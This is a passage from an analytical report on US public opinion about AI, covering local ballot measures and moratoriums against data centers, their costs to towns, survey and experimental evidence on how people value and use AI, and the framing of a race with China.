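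No state has yet voted on banning data centers. In Ohio, the group Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026) reports that the group had collected 76,626 signatures by late June but needed about 413,000 by July 1. It is now aiming for the 2027 ballot. If it kept up the pace of its first three months of collecting, it would reach 413,000 in early July 2027, around the next deadline.

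The campaign for a statewide ban has since come to need more signatures. Ohio sets the requirement at 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reports that turnout in November was a record. Ohioans approved 15 local limits on data centers in the same election.

The petition's slow start is weak evidence about public opinion, because collecting signatures takes money and volunteers. In three counties in the northeast of the state, the group had only 1,431 of the 19,674 signatures it wanted, although nine communities in that area had already adopted moratoriums. But the petition seeks a permanent ban, while the Bowling Green State University poll was about a temporary one.

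### Which towns get to vote

The towns that voted are not a random sample. Of Ballotpedia's 41 November contests, 21 were in Ohio. In most places, a vote happens only if someone objects. Residents who are content with their council's approval of a data center have no reason to start a petition, so their town never appears in the record.

A petition can go a long way toward deciding a vote before it is held, as in Wilmington, Ohio, where voters rejected all four rezonings. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures, or 35% of the number of people who voted in the last election for governor, which implies that about 3,200 people voted in it. They filed 1,529, equal to almost half that number.

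Other petitions never led to a vote, as Ballotpedia's April list shows:

- In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 signatures and needed about 5,000.
- In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives.
- In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.
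- In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed its own data center ordinance, which opponents considered too weak, rather than send it to the voters.

These failures distort the record in different ways. A signature requirement like Joplin's tends to keep towns with weaker or less organized opposition from voting, so the votes that take place make the average town look more hostile than it is. A court ruling like the one in Independence can stop a vote no matter how strong the opposition is.

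The selection of towns that hold votes probably explains why the results are nearly unanimous, but not why they favor limits. Officials, rather than petitioners, put the question to voters in both Monterey Park and Boulder City, Nevada, and the restrictive side won in both. Its smallest margin in the November contests on Miklian's list was 20 points. Most towns would side with developers only if opinion in the places that never voted were very different, and national polls show no sign of that.

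One-sided campaigns may also have widened the margins. Harwood is the only one of these places where residents describe an organized, paid campaign against a limit, and the limit lost by three to one. The breakdowns by Ballotpedia and Miklian don't include campaign spending, so they don't show whether developers elsewhere spent little or spent a lot and lost. Future campaigns could be less one-sided. Rogelberg reports that after the election AI companies began to rebrand their projects and promise communities more benefits. In Mandan, the chamber of commerce already opposes the ban.

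All of these votes took place in the United States, where counties and municipalities control most land use and many let residents force a vote. Miklian cautions that the findings depend on those arrangements. In a country where a national agency chooses the sites, a town might not get to vote.

### What the voters gave up

Wilmington's voters made one of the clearest sacrifices, because they refused to rezone land meant for a specific $6 billion data center. Most of that money would have paid for the building and its computers, but the town still gave up jobs and tax revenue it could have had.

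A town that adopts a six-month pause gives up much less, since a developer may wait. A town that bans data centers may also give up nothing if no company wants to build there. Voters in Port Washington and Grove City gave up nothing immediately, because they kept the right to approve a project later. Adding up the 46 results gives all these decisions equal weight.

A data center's tax revenue helps the whole town, while its noise falls mostly on the nearest households, some of which may be outside the town's limits and have no vote. Even so, majorities of 60% to 88% voted for restrictions. Perhaps people far from the site expect higher electricity bills, sympathize with the neighbors, or think a data center could be built near them next.

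No town gave up AI by voting against data centers, since residents can still use systems that run elsewhere. Ohio's proposed amendment would come closer to sacrificing AI because it would close a whole state, which has about 200 data centers, to new large ones, though developers could still build in the other 49 states.

### AI, a building or a tax deal

The measures' limits concern acres, megawatts, gallons of water, zoning and tax districts, which suggests that voters were judging buildings and money rather than AI itself. A full ban applies to data centers that store photographs as well as those that train AI.

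The arguments in Harwood were also local. Greenwood cites an advocacy group's report that lists residents' worries as noise, water, air quality, electricity bills, traffic and the loss of the town's character. Michael Swartz worried about noise because an elementary school is within about a mile of the site.

The partisan pattern also suggests that views of AI did not decide the votes. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to think that AI is developing too quickly, so if those views had decided the votes, Democratic-leaning places should have been much more restrictive than Republican-leaning ones. Miklian gives two examples from Ohio. In Trenton, where Donald Trump won 77% of the two-party vote in 2024, 79.7% voted for the restrictive side. In Granville, where Kamala Harris won 64.7%, 82.4% did, less than three points more than in Trenton.

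Two towns can't settle the matter, but the restrictive side also won in all 29 of the Republican-leaning places among the 38 that Miklian could match to the 2024 results. How a place votes for president doesn't show how each person in it voted on data centers. The number of Republican-leaning places also mostly reflects where the votes took place, since more than half were in Ohio, which Trump won, so it doesn't mean that Republicans are more hostile to data centers than Democrats are.

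None of this rules out AI as a motive. A person who fears for their job or distrusts technology companies can vote against a data center and give noise as the reason, and ballots don't record reasons. Pollsters could ask voters for their reasons in an exit poll in a town like Mandan. A ballot measure could also test whether safety rules would reduce opposition, as they did in the AI Policy Institute's poll, but no measure on Ballotpedia's list offered voters that option.

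## Do local restrictions stop data centers, and what do communities forgo?

Councils and county boards adopt most limits on data centers, often as moratoriums, and voters decide only a few. To learn whether these limits work, Miklian listed 2,191 data center projects in the United States and matched them by county with 603 moratoriums and other restrictions that local governments adopted between January 2017 and October 2026. The restrictions came from 445 counties, about one in seven nationwide.

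Of the 603 restrictions, 534 date from 2026, 58 from 2025 and 11 from earlier years. Some of that jump may reflect how the inventory was compiled. The systematic search ran only from May to July 2026, so it could easily have missed older pauses that had lapsed, and 234 records are flagged for further checking. But opposition in the polls rose steeply over the same period, so most of the jump is probably real.

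### When local governments act

When local governments restrict data centers, they tend to do so soon after a project becomes public. Among counties with a dated announcement, 33 adopted their first restriction in the announcement month or the five months after it, nine in the next six months and twelve in the year after that. In each of the first six months, the chance of a first restriction was about 1.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Over those six months, that adds up to roughly one extra county in ten adopting a restriction. After that, the difference fell to half a point a month or less.

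Even so, only 189 of the 703 counties on Miklian's list with at least one project had adopted a restriction by October 2026.

The other 256 counties that adopted restrictions had no recorded project. Miklian argues that a council that acts this early removes its county from consideration before any company has named a site. Some of these counties may have had an unannounced project, because developers often negotiate with officials under nondisclosure agreements, a practice that the Federation of American Scientists' *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026) criticizes. Counties without a project gave up nothing they already had, so these 256 cases are poor evidence of what people would sacrifice to avoid a data center.

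Councils may also copy each other. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused new data center applications. Seven weeks later, the city council of Waterloo, in another Iowa county, adopted its own pause. Residents there had pressed for it after learning that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. Miklian tested whether restrictions spread between counties where the same opposition group works. The estimates suggest that they do, but the margins of error include no effect.

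### Why the construction gap misleads

Among 898 projects with a known county and announcement month, Miklian then compared those whose county adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement with the rest. The table shows the status of both groups in October 2026.

| Projects | Number | Started construction | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction in the county | 788 | 370 (47%) | 71 (9%) |
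| Early restriction in the county | 110 | 18 (16%) | 24 (22%) |
| Of these, with opposition on record before the restriction | 71 | 17 (24%) | 14 (20%) |
| Of these, with no opposition on record before the restriction | 39 | 1 (3%) | 10 (26%) |

Projects in counties with an early restriction were about two-thirds less likely to start construction, but that gap could largely reflect how new the projects were. Of the 110 projects in restricted counties, 86 were announced in 2026 and had ten months at most to break ground. As a hypothetical, suppose restrictions had no effect, and a tenth of the projects announced in 2026 and half of the older ones had started. Then about 21 of the 110, or 19%, would have started, close to the actual 16%.

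When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap in starts shrank from 31 points to 7.9. The 95% interval runs from a 16.8-point reduction in starts to a 2-point increase, so the data are consistent with a substantial effect or none. The result remained inconclusive when the six-month window was changed or the policy dates were shifted.

The method could also hide a real effect. Miklian matched projects to restrictions by county, but a city's ordinance applies only inside the city, so some of the 110 projects were never subject to the restriction that put them in the group. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications but exempted a Nebius project already under review, which still counts among the 110. Excluding that project widens the gap to 8.8 points, though the interval still includes zero.

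Projects in restricted counties are cancelled more often than projects elsewhere (22% against 9%), even though they are newer. But only eight of the 24 cancellations in restricted counties clearly came after the restriction. Ten came before it, and six came in the same month. In those 16 cases, the developer may have given up because of protests or for reasons unrelated to the neighbors. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a forecast that up to half of the data center projects due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment.

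This is also a reason to be careful with the larger totals in the news. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. That total includes projects that will open a few months late as well as projects that will never be built.

### Why the quiet counties show the largest gap

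Miklian found that restrictions worked best where residents had not organized beforehand, having expected the opposite. After adjustment, projects with an early restriction in counties with no opposition on record before it were 20.2 percentage points less likely to have started than projects without an early restriction. Where opposition was on record, they were only 1.4 points less likely. The difference between the two groups is too large to attribute to chance.

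The most likely explanation is that residents often organize once a developer has applied for a permit, because they then have a specific project to oppose. A moratorium on new applications comes too late to stop that project. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more in March 2026, but kept the old rules for two projects already in permitting. A moratorium passed before anyone protests is more likely to cover a project that has no permits yet.

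Another possibility is that projects that provoke no protest are often vague plans that would not have started anyway. The record of protests is also poor. Language models checked the group named in each of 100 entries from one opposition tracker against the source excerpts, and found full textual support for seven and partial support for ten. Some counties with no recorded protest may have had protests that nobody wrote about. Only fifteen of the projects with an early restriction have a full year of follow-up so far, so more time would help to settle the question.

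### What towns turn down

What a town gives up by refusing a data center depends on the deal it would otherwise have had, and the developer's announced investment is a bad guide to that. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the developer Vantage is building a $15 billion campus with OpenAI and Oracle. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* reports that the April vote on future tax districts doesn't affect the campus. The City of Port Washington expects more than 4,000 construction jobs and more than 1,000 long-term ones. WPR reports the mayor's estimate that one data center could add $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion to the city's total valuation of just over $1 billion, and might halve property taxes.

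The tax deal postpones most of that. Vantage, rather than the city, pays for major infrastructure up front, and the new property tax repays the company for up to 20 years (FOX6 News, *Port Washington data center development agreement approved*). Vantage pays tax on the land separately. Under the agreement the city reviewed in August 2025, this came to $650,000 a year in new revenue from 2027, and Vantage would also pay up front for $175 million of infrastructure, such as water mains and sewage treatment (Daily Reporter, 2025).

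In the *Amended Complaint* (2026), opponents who are suing over the district put Vantage's reimbursement and interest at more than $458.6 million over 18 years. That is about $25 million a year, nearly 40 times the $650,000. They argue that this is in effect a gift of public tax funds and that the project didn't need a subsidy.

Whether they are right depends on what Vantage would have done without the district. If it would have built anyway, the city gave away hundreds of millions of dollars. If it would have gone elsewhere, the city gave up only tax that it would never have collected, and got jobs and new water mains in return. The sum is about 3% of the project's cost, so the company could plausibly have managed without it, but 3% may still matter to a developer choosing between two similar towns. Either way, a town that turned down the same deal would forgo the jobs, the water mains,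 $650,000 a year and, about two decades later, a much larger tax base, but not $25 million a year.

Amazon paid about $34 million in property taxes and fees in Morrow County, Oregon, in 2023, after a tax break of $66 million (Fortune, 2024). King George County, Virginia, can expect $100 million to $120 million a year from a data center campus once the developer finishes it, according to Virginia Business. The county's supervisors approved the campus unanimously.

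Matthews, North Carolina, a suburb of Charlotte, gave up a data center that would have funded half of the city's budget, according to *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026). The developers took the project off the council's agenda in October 2025 after the mayor, John Higdon, told them it would lose unanimously. Higdon said messages from residents were "999 to one against" and was sure that any council member who voted for the project would lose office.

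People who write to a council aren't a representative sample of the town, and residents who wanted lower taxes had less reason to write. But the council members had more at stake than anyone who answers a poll, and they evidently believed the messages. In nearby Mooresville, a developer withdrew a plan that promised nearly 200 full-time jobs and hundreds of millions of dollars in tax revenue over two decades, according to Charlotte Stories' *Public Backlash Halts Proposed Mooresville Earnhardt Estate Data Center*.

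### Do payments and guarantees change minds?

Developers have begun to offer residents money directly. NorthPoint Development wants to build up to 15 data center buildings on 1,300 acres in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania. The township rejected the plan in November 2025 on zoning grounds, NorthPoint sued and lost, and the township enacted a six-month moratorium (PhillyVoice's *A data center developer is offering $10,000 payments* (2026)). In June 2026 NorthPoint wrote to about 4,500 households and promised each $10,000 if the first building was approved. It also offered $120 million over 15 years for the police and other local purposes. The two offers total nearly $37,000 per household, in a place where the median household earns about $60,000 a year.

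The payment happens to match the median sum named by people in the University of Virginia's survey who didn't support a local data center. If those answers held in real life, the offer should have won over about half of such people in Hazle. TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026) reports that some residents were interested, but many called the money a bribe or thought it too little to make up for a fall in their homes' value. No one seems to have counted how many residents held each view. By late September the township had not changed its position, and the dispute was still in court.

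There are good reasons for the offer to do worse than the survey would predict. The survey described a tax rebate, which sounds more respectable than a check from a developer. A flat payment also gives a family next to the site the same amount as a family miles away, and Ed Parks, a neighbor, accused the company of trying to divide them. Residents don't have to support the project to collect the money, because every household would get it if the building went up.

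Other places have accepted money. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) lists a $15 million animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas, $50,000 bonuses for teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and $10 million for a recreation center in Saline, Michigan. In Pennsylvania, the developer of a proposed center in Kline Township will pay $15.5 million for uses such as farmland preservation and nonprofits (Parker, 2026, *Kline data developer to pay $15.5M in Schuylkill*). Frederick County, Maryland, negotiated $110 million and environmental requirements (Frederick Pulse, 2026, *County Executive Announces $110 Million Community Benefit Agreement*).

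None of this proves that the money changed a decision. Fortune (2026) reports that a local vote in Saline went against the data center and construction began within weeks anyway, so the recreation center there isn't evidence that the community consented. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) compares ten signed agreements between local governments and developers. To learn what payments achieve, researchers would also need to see the offers that failed, many of which are secret.

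There is similarly little evidence about guarantees on bills and clean power. Vantage must pay, under a special rate, for all of the power infrastructure that its Port Washington campus needs, and it promises to match any non-renewable energy with renewable energy (City of Port Washington). The council approved the project, but a few months later two-thirds of voters chose to limit the next tax district. The guarantee on bills didn't end the dispute, though the vote was about taxes and so doesn't show that the guarantee was worthless. The developers in Matthews had also promised environmentally friendly features.

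Offering a smaller building may help a developer win approval more than offering money. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, approved one application after the developer agreed to reduce the building's square footage, according to Capstone's *Data Center Investors Face Growing Risk From Local Opposition*. Capstone, which advises investors, expects county boards to keep approving most projects while demanding more say over the details.

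That forecast may already be out of date. Officials and others who spoke to the Federation of American Scientists in 2026 said that until recently people complained about noise, air pollution or how close the data centers were to their homes, but that many now oppose data centers in general. A developer can reduce noise with a wall or a larger setback, but that won't satisfy someone who objects to the whole industry.

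### Is it cheap to refuse?

Perhaps these towns gave up little, because the data center is built elsewhere and their residents use the same AI as everyone else. Aldrich, a professor at Northeastern University, says of developers who meet organized resistance, "They relocate" (the university's *Economist Snapshot*). Virginia Business describes developers looking further south for counties with fewer constraints, though scarce land in Loudoun County is also pushing them there. Other developers avoid city councils by building on county land outside any city (CoStar).

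Miklian adds that a company's threat to leave gives it bargaining power over officials who want its investment, but not over residents who want it gone.

The argument is right about AI but understates what a town can lose financially. Matthews lost a sum equal to half its budget, and a data center in another town won't replace it. Residents may also still face higher electricity bills. If the data center is built in the next county and connects to the same regional grid, the town that refused it can still pay a share of new power lines without receiving any of the tax revenue.

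When a data center moves elsewhere, it also affects the people who live near the new site. In *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), the consultancy Carbon Direct finds that the communities most likely to bear an outsized environmental burden are the least represented among those that successfully resist. A refusal that does little harm to one town may therefore do considerable harm to a poorer or less organized one.

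Communities can refuse data centers without losing much of AI's benefit only while enough other places accept them. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the 25 projects that local opposition ended in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. Even if none of those projects moved elsewhere, that is only about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that forecasters expect American data centers to need by 2035. But Fortune counted more than 20 further cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace and the same average size, a year of cancellations would remove about 15 gigawatts, or 14% of the forecast.

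Miklian did not track whether cancelled projects moved to other sites, so it is unknown how much of that capacity is lost. If nearly all of it is built elsewhere, refusals shift the burden to other places and barely affect AI's users. If much of it isn't, people in the towns that refused will eventually get slower or more expensive AI too, and few of them can have considered that when they wrote to their council about the noise.

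## What does people's own use of AI show that surveys do not?

People in towns that turn down data centers still use AI, and so do many Americans who fear what AI will do to the country. In February 2026, 49% of US adults told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. About a quarter used them every day. But *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected it to be good. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting it to be bad, though younger adults use chatbots the most.

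Use may be more common than that. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May that 65% of adults had used a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Differences in wording or sampling probably explain most of the gap between this 65% and the earlier survey's 49%, because use is unlikely to have grown that much in three months.

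In the May survey, 64% of adults also agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. Since 65% use AI weekly, at least 29% must both use it weekly and expect that harm.

People who use AI but tell pollsters they worry about it may be answering two different questions, one about what a chatbot does for them and one about what AI will do to everyone. Pew's results fit this explanation better than the possibility that people don't mean what they tell pollsters. Thirty percent of adults said chatbots helped their own productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Their forecasts were also less negative for their own lives (31% negative, 23% positive) than for society. *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that concern was high, regular use was common, and people wanted lawmakers to rein in AI.

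### The price of a month without AI

One way to measure how much people value AI is to ask what it would take to make them stop using it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the consumer surplus from AI tools, meaning the value that users get beyond what they pay. The method has five steps:

1. Ask each user whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for one month, starting the next morning, for a sum of money. A computer picks the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and each person sees only one.
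2. Fit a curve to the share of people who accept at each price *p*. The formula is 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln *p*)), where α and β set the curve's position and steepness.
3. Find the median, the price at which half of users would accept. It equals e^(−α/β).
4. Find the mean by adding up, for each dollar from $0 to $500, the share of users who would refuse that price. Someone who would hold out for $40 counts in the first 40 of these shares and so adds $40.
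5. Multiply the mean by the number of adult users in the United States, then by 12 months.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean payment to give up AI for a month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median payment | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

*What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen's page tracking the estimates, gives the newest total as $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, while the average user's valuation fell slightly.

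The mean is more than ten times the median, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. The published mean and median imply a curve with β of about 0.41. On that curve, 29% of users would refuse $100, and the part above $100 contributes more than two-thirds of the mean. The curve also implies that about 18% would refuse $500, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% did. A curve with the same median that matched the 12% would give a mean of roughly $100. But the researchers capped valuations at $500, which lowers the estimate.

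The typical user is much less attached to AI than the headline figure suggests. Half of users would go without it for a month for about $11, less than the usual $20 price of a premium plan. The median matters more than the mean in politics because each person has one vote, however much they value AI. But attachment is growing. The median was 52 cents in a smaller survey in December 2024, and frequent users' median valuation was about $37 higher than that of infrequent users.

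The answers are probably inflated, because people were responding to hypothetical offers and said what they would accept rather than what they would pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that future work check the estimates against real behavior.

Even a perfect estimate would leave out harms to other people, as subscription prices do, because each respondent considered only their own month without AI. The researchers say their total does not capture AI's full effect on welfare. It excludes producers' gains and side effects such as addiction, lost expertise and changes in the pace of scientific discovery.

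### Do people pay more for human-made work?

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by humans than for work generated by AI, but they had no money at stake. Experiments with real money have found little sign that people pay more for human work.

These experiments use a procedure that rewards honesty. The buyer names the most they would pay, a computer draws a random price, and the buyer pays that price only if it is below their maximum. Buyers who misstate their maximum risk overpaying or missing something they wanted.

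In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 Americans read the first part of a short story written by GPT-4. They told half the readers that ChatGPT had written it and let the other half believe that the author Jason Brown had. They then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus readers would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the end.

Readers who thought the story was by AI rated it clearly lower, especially for authenticity. But the two groups' offers differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, and the typing time by less than 2%. Even the 36.6% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing offered about the same whether they thought the author was AI or human. The experiment could have missed a small premium for human writing. People halfway through a story may also want to know the ending whoever wrote it, so authorship might matter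 more to someone choosing a book in a shop.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, built a market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Some designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI model designed others by itself using the same agent. Buyers then said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of a plain original.

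In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers'. Games by professionals in creative jobs also sold for less than the AI's. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the humans' when buyers didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance. Buyers who weren't told who had designed the games couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Those who were told remembered the designer correctly for 92.8% of games, so they had noticed the information.

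In one version, the researchers told buyers that a human designer would receive whatever maximum they named. Raising that maximum by 10 cents gave the designer 10 cents more but cost the buyer only about half a cent on average, because there was a one-in-ten chance that the random price would fall in the added range, and the buyer would then overpay by about 5 cents on average. Buyers still showed no measurable preference for human work, although some may not have worked out how little it cost to help.

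Conlon and Schwardmann caution that their results may not apply to music or books by famous artists, or when the buyer knows the maker. Neither experiment covers the jobs people most want humans to do, such as those of clergy and therapists. But for ordinary creative products, what people say in surveys about paying extra for human work is a poor guide to what they will buy.

People sometimes spend money to show disapproval of AI use. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), 491 participants could give up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had completed a task with or without an LLM. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied entirely on the model. They may have been punishing what looked like cheating rather than AI use itself, since those people earned money with less effort.

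### Does knowing the costs make people use AI less?

Few users know how much energy or water their use of AI requires, so using it doesn't show that they accept this consumption. Researchers have tested whether telling them changes how they use AI.

In *When LLMs Slow Down*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 89 American computer science students a chatbot with a normal mode and five "eco" modes, which emitted less carbon but answered more slowly. The chatbot displayed the delay and the estimated emissions. Students used the mildest eco mode, which produced text at about half the normal speed, in about 45% of interactions. They used the slowest, which ran at about a tenth of the normal speed, in fewer than 5%. Students with stronger environmental values were more willing to use the eco modes at first, but they too gave them up as the delays grew.

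So some people will give up a little convenience for the environment. But the conditions favored that choice, because the students were taking a compulsory ethics course and the menu labeled the slower modes "eco". Waiting longer for an answer is also a much smaller sacrifice than going without one.

In *GPTFootprint* (2025), nine people spent a week using a browser extension that showed the environmental impact of their ChatGPT queries. They often reacted emotionally but kept using ChatGPT as before because it was so useful. Nine people are too few to support a general conclusion, but it makes sense that they didn't change, because the saving from a single query is very small. Kim and colleagues showed students a year's worth of savings for that reason.

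In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) tested whether a warning about harm to learning changes what parents will pay for their children to use AI. They asked 993 American parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenage child. One participant in 100 actually received the subscription or cash. All the parents read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks. A random half also read about an experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when later tested without it.

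The warning led these parents to believe, on average, that AI harms students' reasoning. It had almost no effect on what they would pay for AI, but it raised the share who would prefer that no student use AI from 44% to 57%. In a second experiment, which didn't mention AI's benefits, the warning had a somewhat larger but still small effect on what parents would pay.

### Why users can want limits on what they use

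That result makes sense if parents fear that their child will fall behind. Parents surveyed by Bursztyn and colleagues offered about $11 more for the subscription, an increase of over 60%, when asked to imagine that 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI, rather than 20%. Further experiments suggest that this wasn't because AI's popularity convinced them that it is good. Parents who learned that more teenagers used AI didn't rate its quality significantly higher or become less likely to support a ban.

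A user can also want limits on AI when no one is competing. In an invented example, 1,000 people use an AI tool, and each gains $10 a month from it. But each person's use costs everyone in the group, including that person, 2 cents a month through higher power bills, lost jobs and the risk of accidents. The table shows the effect on one user, Ana.

| Who uses AI | Ana's gain from using it | Ana's share of the costs | Ana's total |
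|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $10.00 | $20.00 | −$10.00 |
| Everyone except Ana | $0 | $19.98 | −$19.98 |
| No one | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If Ana stops using AI by herself, she loses $10 and saves 2 cents, so she keeps using it. If everyone stopped, she would be $10 better off than she is now. She can therefore use AI every day and, without contradicting herself, vote for a rule that stops everyone. This is a collective-action problem, in which each person's best choice leaves the whole group worse off.

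The same numbers show how consumer surplus can mislead. Ana would need $9.98 a month to be the only one to stop using the tool, so a survey would put its value to the group at $9,980 a month. But the tool makes the group $10,000 a month worse off. If each person's use cost everyone half a cent instead, the tool would make the group $5,000 a month better off, but Ana would still need almost $10 to stop. Her use and the payment she would need therefore don't show whether the tool helps or harms the group.

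Social media provides evidence of such a trap. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with college students about TikTok and Instagram. The apps seemed to make students better off by the standard measure, but worse off once the researchers counted the effects on people who don't use them. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) summarizes the result as large numbers of people using platforms they wish didn't exist.

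No one seems to have run the same test on adults' use of chatbots. The experiment with parents comes closest, but the parents could support a ban in a survey without giving anything up. A stronger test would give the parents at one school a binding vote on keeping AI out of all their children's schoolwork for a term, and vary how much each family had to pay if the ban passed.

The collective-action argument, that buying one human-written story won't save writers' jobs, doesn't justify every gap between what people say and what they do. In the game market, a buyer's offer went straight to the designer, so one person's choice did make a difference, but buyers still offered no more for human work.

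### Downloading a Chinese chatbot

Americans' use of Chinese technology also seems at odds with their stated concerns. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) notes that the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's app stores after its release in January 2025. In a survey that spring, 72% of Americans rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 6 or more out of 10. A third of American adults also used TikTok, despite calls to shut it down on national security grounds.

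The downloads don't show that the worried Americans were insincere. An app can top the charts even if only a small share of the public downloads it, and the other 28% of Americans were more than enough to put DeepSeek's app there. Some worried people surely downloaded it too, but Ana's reasoning applies to them as well, since the app was free and one more user adds almost nothing to China's position in AI.

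Concern about China didn't stop the app from becoming a hit. An experiment could measure how much extra people would pay to avoid a Chinese chatbot by offering them equally good American and Chinese ones at different prices.

### When use is evidence of acceptance

People's use of AI is good evidence that they accept a downside if it affects them, they know about it and they could avoid it by stopping. For example, the students who waited longer for lower-carbon answers accepted the delay. Use is weaker evidence about privacy. In Pew's survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Those who use chatbots anyway probably accept some of that risk, but avoiding chatbots wouldn't protect them from an AI-assisted hack of their bank.

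Use is weaker evidence when people have little choice. In the same survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, probably not always by choice. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which search engines often display without being asked. Habit also weakens the evidence. Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of LLM users felt they were becoming too dependent on LLMs for answers, and these people may keep using AI without thinking it a good bargain.

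People's use of AI is almost no evidence that they accept the costs it imposes on others, such as lost jobs, pollution near a data center or the risk of a catastrophe, because users who object to those costs are in Ana's position.

People's use of AI does show which rules they would resist. A rule that took chatbots away would anger the large minority of users who would refuse $100 to go without them for a month. But requiring companies to test new systems before release would take nothing away from people who are content with the tools they already have, so their daily use of AI is no reason to doubt them when they say they want such rules.

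## Does the argument about beating China change what people accept?

Many officials and AI companies argue that safety rules, such as required testing before release, would make the United States lose its lead over China. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes slowing AI development for that reason, even as leaders of AI companies call for a slowdown.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces how governments and companies use the argument about beating China, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. A month later, OpenAI wrote to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which never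 became law. Supporters of the ban said the country would otherwise lose the race.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes three assumptions behind the argument: that a country that drops its rules gains a lasting lead, that the rules slow companies down, and that the extra speed adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which is evidence against the first assumption. But if leads are that short, a few months of extra testing could be enough to lose one, so the same figure also supports dropping the rules.

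Politicians use the race to argue for many policies besides deregulation. Mollenkamp's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* describes Republicans who cited it to support faster permits and more coal power, and Democrats who cited it to support limits on selling advanced chips to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Mollenkamp that the competition is real, but that people use it to "unlock" policies that Congress should judge on their own merits.

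### How much Americans want the lead

In RAND's spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. About 37% chose 10, which meant "critical to U.S. national interest". Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that the 3,488 adults it surveyed in June 2026 attached less importance to US leadership, though they chose from verbal answers instead of a numerical scale.

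| Group | Extremely or very important that the US leads | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 34% | 35% | 29% |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Ages 65 and older | 56% | 30% | 11% |

The two surveys' results are compatible. RAND's 72% includes 15% who chose 6 or 7, many of whom would presumably have told Pew that the lead was "somewhat important". The 43% is a better estimate of how many people care a lot.

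The public rates competing with China as less important than AI safety when asked about each goal separately. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China, compared with about 8 in 10 for keeping AI under human control. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control but differed on competition with other countries.

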